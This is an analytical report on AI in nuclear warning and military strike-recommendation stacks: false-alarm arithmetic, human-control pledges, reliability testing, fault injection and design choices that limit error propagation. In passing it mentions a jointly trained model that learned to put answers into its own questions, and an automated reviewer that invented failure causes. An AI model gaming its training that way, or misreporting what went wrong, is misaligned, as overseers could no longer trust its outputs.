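Sources disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear operations. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues wrote that AI integration was very likely already under way. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to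 Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The statement referred to analysing large streams of data, which could mean anything from missile warning to routine intelligence work.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is reassuring about launch systems, but planning and intelligence analysis are the areas that worry Shanahan, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

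The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, supports and extends Shanahan's argument. It argues that the AI tools already used in conventional wars could affect how leaders interpret nuclear warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. It also questions what human control would mean if AI shortened decision times so much that people had to rely on AI to keep up.

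### Could learned components make warning safer?

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened without learned components, and people get tired, misread screens and load the wrong data. A ban on AI in warning systems would leave these problems in place. Agahi describes several ways AI might reduce them. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor.

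Such tools would have had mixed success with the three historical alarms. Software that checks for broken equipment might well have detected the faulty chip in 1980. It would probably have accepted the 1979 test data as real, because that data simulated an attack. In 1983, a comparison with earlier launches could have exposed the reflected sunlight, but only if the model had learned to distinguish such reflections from missile engines.

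The calculation supports the case for AI only if the channels' false alarms stay almost entirely independent. Suppose machine learning cuts each channel's false alarm rate to a tenth, from one in 1,000 windows to one in 10,000. If false alarms remain independent, agreement between two channels means a real attack 99% of the time, compared with 50% before. But if the change also causes the channels to share just 1% of their false alarms, the figure falls back to about 50%. If both channels use the same model and share every false alarm, it falls to 1%, even though each channel produces a tenth as many false alarms as before.

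This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because it assumes that today's channels are fully independent. The American alarms suggest that they weren't in 1979 and 1980. If the channels already share a tenth of their false alarms, cutting each channel's false alarm rate tenfold while leaving that share unchanged raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%. Unless the shared fraction is very small, shared false alarms account for most of the cases where both channels are wrong at once. A learned component therefore makes a two-channel alarm more trustworthy only if it lowers each channel's false alarm rate by a larger factor than it raises the shared fraction. Agahi's examples concern the false alarm rate, and testing one channel's software alone can't measure the shared fraction.

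Sankaran proposes a different use for an algorithm, which is to look for evidence that an alarm is false. It would examine an alert from several perspectives, much as Petrov did, and give decision-makers a reason to wait. Suppose it recognises 90% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1% of real attacks. Adding it to two channels that share a tenth of their false alarms would raise the chance that a remaining alarm is real from 1% to about 9%, but would also slightly increase the risk of missing an attack.

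Nuclear warning provides few examples for a model to learn from. Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alarms and failures of warning systems, but serious ones are rare and each had a different cause. A model trained on the false alarms caused by test data in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 would have had little basis for recognizing a later one caused by sunlight on clouds.

People have sometimes made the right choice without good evidence. During a NATO exercise in 1983, the American general Leonard Perroots decided not to raise readiness in response to signs of a Soviet nuclear alert. A later official review called this decision fortunate but "ill-informed". Sankaran uses the case to argue that human restraint prevented disasters that technology might not have. The same case could equally support an argument for better tools, since the next officer with poor information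 may guess wrong.

Agahi does not claim that the technical gains settle the question. A model may be good at detecting a launch and still lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is an attack. The case for learned components is therefore strongest for narrow tasks at the bottom of the stack, such as spotting a broken sensor, where operators can still check the result against a second source.

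### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The understanding is not binding. It covers the leader's decision but does not mention the sensors, warning centres or intelligence that the leader relies on. It also leaves open what counts as human control and how either country could check that the other is complying. Keating uses the case of the Chinese ship to show the limits of this principle.

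Official American policy goes further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the commitment in similar words in May 2026. The word "informing" could extend the promise to warning and intelligence. But an analyst who forwards a chatbot's answer is a human in the loop, so the promise does not require anyone to check the answer against its source. Shanahan points out that the US State Department led an international declaration on military AI whose draft included similar wording, but whose final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

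All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have endorsed human control in some form, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording varies. Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", regardless of how it uses AI. China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility. Russia told the treaty's 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it had earlier opposed including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

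These differences matter more because governments are not discussing them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of terms such as "human in the loop". As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were still not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the principle necessary but insufficient and urges the nuclear powers to begin with a formal commitment to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

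Wider arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the review conference ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless describes AI as one of the more promising subjects for new agreements. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for rules made now to stay relevant for years, and that some testing standards are already public because the technology has commercial origins. This may help governments agree on a promise about launch decisions, which they have found easy to support in principle. An agreement on Shanahan's neighbouring systems would be much harder to reach, because it would have to cover intelligence tools and conventional weapons that states prefer to keep secret.

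## How can the whole stack be tested, and what can the tests prove?

Suppose testers run the drone's stack from image to recommendation on 3,000 scenes, compare each recommendation with the truth and find no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about

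3/n.

With 95% confidence, the stack therefore fails on at most 0.1% of such scenes. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 scenes takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A stack's failure rate must be well below the claimed limit for it to be likely to pass such a test. A stack that fails on 0.05% of scenes, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. One that fails on 0.01% has a 74% chance. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.16%.

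The rule also assumes independent trials, and 3,000 images of the same truck are not independent. If the scenes come from 100 flights, and all the scenes from one flight succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have 100 trials and a bound of 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that extra failure-free trials can lower an assessor's confidence in a bound. If trials may be correlated, a very long run of successes can suggest that they are, and correlated successes are weaker evidence of reliability than independent ones.

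### End-to-end trials and trials of single layers

The testers could instead run 3,000 trials on each of the five layers separately. To be 95% sure that all five bounds hold, they need 99% confidence in each, which gives a bound of 4.6/3,000, or about 0.15%, per layer. An error in any layer can spoil the result, so the bound for the stack is the sum, about 0.77%. This is nearly eight times the end-to-end bound, although both plans run each layer 3,000 times.

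Most of the difference comes from adding five worst cases that are unlikely to all be true together. A joint analysis avoids this. If the layers' success rates are r₁ to r₅, the probability that all 15,000 layer trials succeed is (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₅)³⁰⁰⁰, which brings the bound for the whole chain back to 0.1%.

But the joint analysis is valid only if each layer's test inputs match the inputs it would receive in service. The end-to-end test doesn't need that assumption, because the stack itself produces each layer's inputs. The end-to-end test also counts only wrong recommendations, so an error that a later layer repairs does not count against the stack. Its result is therefore stronger, even where the two bounds are equal.

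Its weakness is that it applies only to the exact stack the testers ran. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a constant failure probability assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes. If the army replaces the language model, the 3,000 trials no longer describe the stack it uses. Results for single layers can stay valid for longer. Replacing the ranking model doesn't affect the evidence for the other four layers, because none of them uses its output. But replacing the detector changes the inputs to every later layer, so little of the old evidence still applies.

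### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement is that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. A single test copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would still need about 114 years. Repairing faults along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated one program's record and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

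*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports how the estimated reliability of a real command and control system changed during testing. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer.

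They also calculated what a long run without failures should mean to someone who knows nothing else about the system. After t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

A command stack may not need anything close to aircraft reliability, and systems that make decisions less often are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their reliability target would take 1.1 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, but 1.3 years for one that makes a single decision a day. The drone's stack is closer to the second case. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it, and for the drone, someone has to find out what was really standing beside the road.

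Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that its basic message was still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but people then had to trust the simulator and the "oracle", which decides whether an answer is right. If the oracle is wrong for one scene in 1,000, a test with 30,000 scenes contains about 30 mislabelled scenes, while a stack that fails once in 10,000 scenes produces only about three failures.

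Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Strigini (2025) says in *A brief update on inevitable doubt* that writing out the probability argument may show that a claim is outlandish but that a more modest one is provable.

### Evidence from outside the test

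One way to address these limits is to include what engineers already know about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits that partial belief and uses the one that gives the worst result.

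Suppose assessors have some confidence, from experience with similar systems, that the drone's stack fails at most once in 100,000 scenes. The table shows how many failure-free trials they need to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 scenes.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior evidence can save a lot of testing, but the assessors then have to justify their prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record alone supports only modest confidence. If a contractor's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new system is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted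 measure of similarity.

An assessor also can't use one cautious set of beliefs for every claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst-case beliefs depend on the claim. Beliefs that are cautious about an upper bound on the failure rate differ from those that are cautious about the next 1,000 decisions.

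Another option is to prove parts of the system correct. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers a nuclear reactor protection system so simple that it may have no faults. If an assessor is 70% confident that it has none before testing, and the trials are independent, about 21,000 failure-free trials support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. A learned component can't benefit from this kind of confidence because it is known to be wrong on some inputs. A programmed part of the stack, such as a rule that blocks any strike near a listed school, could. But a proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it doesn't rule out a school missing from the list.

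A 2025 National Academies report found that proofs about neural networks did not yet extend to the models in real use. Researchers had compared the best verification tools on small collections of simple images, and the report judged those tools orders of magnitude short of what current vision models would require. Even with faster tools, proving that a model correctly recognizes a rocket launcher, for example, would require a formal definition of what one looks like.

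### Weighting tests by real use

Testers can also learn more from the same tests by weighting them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the chance Opᵢ that the next input falls in it and the share λᵢ of its inputs that the model gets wrong. The overall failure rate is

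λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The earlier example of a detector on a foggy coast used this formula with two cells, clear and foggy. Only the weights changed on the coast, so the testers could calculate the new error rate without testing any more images.

Dong and colleagues use far more cells, 62,500 in their simplest example. They estimate the weights from data collected while the system is in use and test each cell by drawing random inputs from it. In that example, the model was wrong on 1.8% of an ordinary test set, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.49%.

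The lower figure may not be closer to the truth. If a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the model's majority answer as correct, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell counts as perfect there. Drainage pipes could fall in such a cell if none of the developers' images shows them. The method also assumes that the collected data represent real use, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect training data evenly across categories.

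### Driving, war and nuclear warning

Real use provides the most direct evidence, and automated driving now has a lot of it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published analyses covering well over 100 million driverless miles, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Injury crashes are frequent enough to count over that distance, but American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash just to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A long record is also weak evidence about situations the cars have rarely met.

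War also produces many cases. The US campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data, but it is often hard to find out afterwards which decisions were right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. CNN could not establish what the Chinese ship was carrying after officials called off the boarding, and a strike may destroy the evidence altogether.

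The enemy also adapts. If it starts covering launchers with tarpaulins in transit because the drones keep finding them, scenes recorded last month will no longer represent what the drones will see next month.

For nuclear warning, engineers can at least count false alarms in peacetime. A system that makes one decision every ten minutes makes 52,560 a year, and a year without a false alarm puts the false alarm rate at no more than about one in 17,500 decisions. Showing that the rate is no more than one in a million would take 57 years without a false alarm or a change to the system. Engineers have never been able to measure the detection rate in a real attack, so they have to rely on test launches and simulations.

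### Testing each layer on its real inputs

Testers can start by running the whole stack on recorded raw data, saving each layer's output, and having people determine the right answer at each step. They can then score each layer on the input it actually received from the layer before it. The classifier described earlier would have scored 95% on hand-made inputs, but it scored 90% on the detector's boxes.

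The National Academies recommend cataloguing scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a required level of performance for each. This prevents good results in common scenarios from hiding poor results in rare ones. A separate team should collect the test data and write its own data requirements. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are sound.

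The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the car needed to brake in 500 of those cases, the monitor's miss rate is 0.4%. If the log records only the total of four failures, the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 0.8%, even though the overall failure rate is 0.008%. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious calculations from such coarse logs can give dangerously optimistic results.

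Natural errors are often too rare to measure a layer's correction rate. If the detector is wrong on 1% of scenes, 3,000 scenes give the tracker about 30 wrong boxes. If the tracker rejects half of them, the 95% interval for its correction rate runs from about 32% to 68%.

### Planting errors

Fault injection solves this problem by letting testers create as many wrong inputs as they want. Pan and colleagues studied how errors spread in a driving simulator whose modules exchange messages over shared channels. They placed a small program between two modules that added noise to camera images or deleted points from laser scans before passing the messages on. They could choose which module to disturb, when, and with what probability.

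For the drone, testers could run every scene twice, once as recorded and once with a false box added. If the stack always gives the same output for the same input, any difference in the recommendation comes from the false box. With a language model in the chain, testers may have to run each version several times to separate the box's effect from random variation.

Suppose testers plant 1,000 false boxes in the detector's output, and these lead to 400 false tracks and 150 wrong recommendations. The tracker stops most of the errors, and 15% lead to a wrong recommendation. If the detector draws a false box in 1% of real scenes, testers might expect false boxes to cause wrong recommendations in 0.15% of scenes.

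That estimate depends on whether the planted boxes resemble the detector's real false boxes. Boxes placed at random mostly contain grass and road, which return no radar echo, so the tracker rejects them. The real ones tend to contain solid objects such as pipes. If the tracker accepts 60% of those, the true figure is 0.6%, four times the estimate. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying errors the detector has made.

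Fault injection also can't show how often a fault occurs, and testers inject only the faults they have thought of. If they disturb one sensor at a time, they miss what happens when fog affects two sensors at once.

### Measuring joint failures

Components that are meant to back each other up have to be tested on the same scenes at the same time, because their separate miss rates don't determine how often both miss. Butler and Finelli show how misleading a test that records no joint failures can be. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would calculate a system failure rate of three in 100 million hours, when the real rate would be more than 300 times as high.

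Testers can find more joint failures by concentrating on difficult conditions. The two detectors in the earlier example each missed 10.5% of vehicles in fog. If their errors are independent within fog, 2,000 foggy scenes with a vehicle should produce about 22 joint misses, enough to notice if the real number is twice as high. In ordinary weather, 2,000 scenes would produce about one. The testers can then weight the result by how common fog is. This works for fog because someone suspected that fog causes joint failures, but it won't reveal a shared gap in the training data that nobody has thought of.

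### Searching for the worst case

Random scenes rarely contain the unusual combinations that break a system, so testers also search for them. A program can vary the light, the angle and the objects beside the road, keep the changes that bring the stack closer to a wrong recommendation, and repeat. The search should score the final recommendation, not the detector's output, because a large detector error may do no harm if the tracker discards the box, while a slight shift of the box may change the label and, with it, the recommendation.

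The National Academies also suggest altering backgrounds and other details that should not matter. If the label changes from "launcher" to "truck" when sand replaces grass, the classifier has probably learned an accidental pattern.

A search for failures can prove that one is possible but can't show how often it will happen. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a test that finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which an aircraft's warning sounds too late. The developers still need the failure rate to tell whether the system meets its requirement. An estimated rate also needs a margin of error. Three failures in 1,000 random runs suggest a rate of 0.3%, but a system with a true rate of 0.1% would produce three or more failures about 8% of the time.

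The error rate matters less when an opponent can choose the input. An enemy who finds one pattern of netting that makes launchers look like trucks can put it on every launcher. For a military stack, a single easily reproduced failure may be more serious than a higher rate of random errors. Testers who search for such failures and find none have only weak reassurance, because the opponent may search longer or in other places.

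### Contracts between layers

Compositional verification checks each part of the chain separately, then uses the results to derive a property of the whole. One version, assume-guarantee reasoning, links contracts like those Burton proposed for single components.

Suppose the detector's contract assumes visibility above two kilometres and guarantees that every box contains exactly one vehicle. The tracker's contract assumes one vehicle per box and guarantees one vehicle per track. The classifier's contract assumes one vehicle per track and guarantees the right name. Each guarantee meets the next layer's assumption, so if every layer satisfies its contract, the classifier will give the right name whenever visibility is above two kilometres.

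Learned components will sometimes break their contracts. If layer k does so with probability at most εₖ when its assumptions hold, the chain fails with probability at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

If each of five layers breaks its contract in at most 0.1% of cases, the chain fails in at most 0.5% of cases, even if the layers' errors are correlated. This bound is conservative because it counts errors that later layers correct.

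The method's main advantage is that when someone replaces a layer, the engineers need to check only the new component against the old contract. But this works only if the contract states everything that later layers rely on. In the earlier example of the tighter boxes, the classifier had come to rely on how much of its box a vehicle filled. A contract that specified only "one vehicle per box" would have allowed the change.

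The contract method also assumes that the conditions outside the stack, such as visibility, hold in practice, and that the testers measured each εₖ on inputs like those in service. Nobody can prove mathematically that a box contains a real vehicle, so that part of the argument still relies on tests and the 3/n rule.

Engineers can also work backwards from the result they need. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in a case study of an autonomous aircraft. Their method calculates the condition a vision network's outputs must meet to keep the rest of the system safe, without analysing the network itself. Software can then monitor the network in operation and raise an alarm when its outputs break that condition. Similarly, Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures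 combine into an accident, to turn a limit for the whole system into a limit for each component.

### Testing again after an update

An update can make a stack worse even when the new component is better, so the old end-to-end result no longer applies. Testers don't always have to start again, though. They can run the old and new stacks on the same 3,000 new scenes, without labeling them. If the two stacks give the same recommendation on every scene, then with 95% confidence they differ on at most 0.1% of scenes. The new stack can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ. So if the earlier test showed, also with 95% confidence, that the old stack fails on at most 0.1% of scenes, the new one fails on at most 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence.

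If the old and updated stacks disagree on 40 scenes, people need to judge only those 40. This saves less work when the update is meant to change many recommendations. The comparison can't find errors that both versions share, and it relies on the old test still representing current conditions.

Repairs need to be tested like other updates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most software reliability models assume that repairs work, although a repair can add a worse fault than the one it removes. To be confident in the repaired program, engineers have to see it run for a long time without failure.

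Salako and Muhammad describe research on releasing new versions in stages. A car maker limits the use of a new version while there is little evidence of its safety, then extends it as the record of safe operation grows. A military unit could similarly run a new stack during operations without showing its recommendations to the commander, then compare them with what people decided. This would expose the stack to real inputs at little risk, but it would not test how a commander reacts to its advice.

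### Exercises with people

Only an exercise with people can measure how a commander reacts. The organisers mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and record how often officers open the images, notice the problem and stop the strike in time. They should also record how often officers reject correct recommendations.

Measuring the officers' correction rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, as they might be in service, the officers have to review 10,000 recommendations to see that many errors. An exercise with errors in half the recommendations needs only 200, but it will probably overstate how well the officers perform, because people find frequent errors more easily than rare ones.

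Airports avoid this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into routine luggage screening. A command post could similarly plant false recommendations in daily work, but without a reliable way to remove them before anyone acted, it would risk repeating NORAD's 1979 false alarm.

Even a realistic exercise can't reproduce everything. Officers know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they may check more carefully because someone is watching. The errors the organisers consider plausible may also differ from the errors the stack makes.

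### What civil standards require

Salako and Muhammad summarise the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous development and testing must be. The standard requires tests of individual software components and of the integrated software.

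ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when nothing is broken, such as the drone's classifier mistaking pipes for a launcher. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence behind a safety claim.

Older standards fit learned components less well. In aviation, DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour and extensive testing, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased its predecessor as demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting some other, insufficient method because nobody could prove that the system achieved it. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states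 that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

None of this amounts to an established way of testing a chain of learned components. The National Academies found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating machine learning once it is part of a larger system or in operation. They also noted that testers can try a component that flags unfamiliar inputs only on unfamiliar objects they already have. The test assumes that these objects resemble the ones the component will meet, which no one can check before deployment.

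### Testing at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's rules are strictest for weapons. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and further testing after changes. A stack that only advises a commander may fall outside the directive. In December 2024 the department added a manual on operational testing, or testing under realistic conditions, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

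In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, explain that the department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements unless they are set by law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

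A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes the reliability and controllability of AI, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to carry out assurance and directed no funding to it. On 1 May the department had increased the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation staff or facilities to match. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

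Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of old barriers to adoption overdue, but argue that poorly tested models will slow adoption because operators avoid systems they don't trust. Their article is a commentary. The board's power to waive tests doesn't show how many it has waived.

The 30-day rule leaves little time for the tests described here. If an officer needs 15 minutes to judge one recommendation, 3,000 end-to-end trials take 750 hours, or about a month's work for five people. Running 30,000 trials in a month would take about 47 people, and Hegseth's order left 46 in the test office.

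## Which designs keep errors from travelling upward?

A designer can make a stack more reliable without improving any single model in it, most simply by using fewer layers. If each layer errs on 1% of scenes, a chain of five goes wrong on 4.9% of them and a chain of three on 3.0%. But merging three of the five layers into one larger model gains nothing if that model errs as often as the three did together.

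### One model in place of several

Car developers have taken this idea furthest. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to steering with one neural network. Developers train such a network end to end, comparing its final action with the desired one and adjusting every part to reduce the difference.

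The parts of a network like this exchange dense features, which are long lists of numbers, so no layer has to reduce the scene to a label. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that this exchange preserves information about the scene and limits the accumulation of errors. In the drone's stack, the 40% chance that a camouflaged vehicle is a launcher could then reach the last step. But passing on more detail doesn't always help. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perceptual data before the planner received it made simulated driving considerably more robust. The paper also reports that networks trained to copy human drivers can learn to respond to the wrong cues, and that tests on recorded drives hardly reveal this fault.

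The main drawback of using a single network is that people can no longer see where an error began. If the car hits a pedestrian, engineers can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the person or misjudged where the person was going. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company had used separate modules "because it was so much easier to debug", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that the loss of interpretability makes it harder to verify a system and guarantee its safety, and that modular designs still dominate the systems in use.

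Waymo has compromised by moving from many specialised models to a few large ones while rejecting a single black box, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo trains its models end to end, but they still output readable objects and road features that software can check while the car drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and the company gave no error rates for either design. Waymo's design may also differ less from Wayve's than the companies' marketing suggests. Wayve advertises a single model, but Understanding AI notes that its diagrams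 include a "safety expert sub-system".

Under this compromise, engineers would train the drone's detector, tracker and classifier together while keeping their boxes, tracks and names visible. They would still have to test those outputs, because joint training can change what a layer does, as it did for the model that learned to put answers into its questions.

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) directly compared different numbers of handovers in a small experiment with language models. Agents received 40 invented cases of value-added tax on sales, many of them across borders. Each case required five linked decisions, such as which country's rules apply and who owes the tax. Santos kept the tools and the underlying model the same and varied how many workers shared the decisions. In a second round, Santos replaced one decision in each case with a false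 record in the correct format.

| Layout | Right without a false record | Right with a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 56.0% |
| Coordinator and one worker | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| Coordinator and two workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Coordinator and three workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Coordinator and five workers | 77.0% | 31.0% |

Dividing the work seemed to help a little when every record was genuine, although none of the planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With a false record, the single agent lost 19.5 points and the divided layouts lost 46 to 48.5. The experiment probably overstates the single agent's advantage, because Santos inserted the false record after the single agent had finished all five decisions. A single agent that made the same mistake itself would have based its later decisions on that mistake.

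### Keeping the source attached

A designer can also keep the handovers and make them easier to check. Each claim would link to the record it came from and to every step in between. In the drone's assessment, the words "rocket launcher" would link to the classifier's output, then to the track, the box and the original image. A person could open the image immediately, and a program could compare the sentence with the classifier's output.

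The links mainly save time. Suppose 40 recommendations arrive in an hour and the commander needs 15 minutes to trace one of them to its image. The commander can check four, or 10%. If links cut the time to two minutes, the commander can check 30, or 75%. With the rates used earlier for noticing an error and acting on it, the commander's correction rate rises from 7.2% to

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 54%.

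This assumes that the commander spends the whole hour checking and does so equally well at the faster pace.

Links can also expose false confirmation. If a recommendation to strike a building and the list that supports it both lead back to one database entry, a reviewer can see that there is only one source, and how old it is.

*Trace2Skill* (2026) gives some evidence that access to sources changes a reviewer's conclusions. It compared two automated reviewers that diagnosed why an AI agent had failed. One could open the agent's files and test possible fixes, while the other saw only a log of the agent's actions. When the log contained an error message about unreadable data, the log-only reviewer blamed that error in 57% of cases, while the reviewer with file access blamed it in 14%. In one case, the log-only reviewer invented three causes of failure for an output that was correct. The audit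 covered only 33 cases, and the percentages don't measure how often blaming the error was wrong.

A link helps only if someone compares the claim with what the link leads to. Each of the false tax records cited a plausible but wrong rule. In the layout with two workers, 90% of the runs with a false record passed the automatic checks, and 62% of those gave a wrong answer. The checks tested whether a decision cited a rule and agreed with it, so a decision could pass by agreeing with a rule that didn't apply.

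Secrecy makes source tracking harder in intelligence work. An officer may not have permission to read the intercept behind a claim, so someone with access has to check it and confirm the result. Source tracking also can't correct a source that is wrong or out of date, as the database entry for the school in Minab was.

### Letting a layer answer "unknown"

A layer can also stop an error by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading wrong answers against the cost of declining. A layer should decline if

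chance of error > cost of declining / cost of an error.

The convoy's 5% threshold for a detour came from the same comparison.

Researchers describe the trade-off in terms of coverage and risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions a model answers, and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. It compares methods at the same coverage because a model can lower its risk by answering fewer questions.

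In the earlier group of 100 objects that the classifier labelled "truck", 80 had 99% confidence and 20 had 60%. If the classifier labels them all, about 8.8 labels are wrong. If it leaves the 20 less confident cases unlabelled, only 0.8 of the remaining 80 labels are wrong, so coverage falls to 80% and risk falls from 8.8% to 1%. The classifier avoids eight errors but leaves 20 objects undecided, 12 of which it would have labelled correctly.

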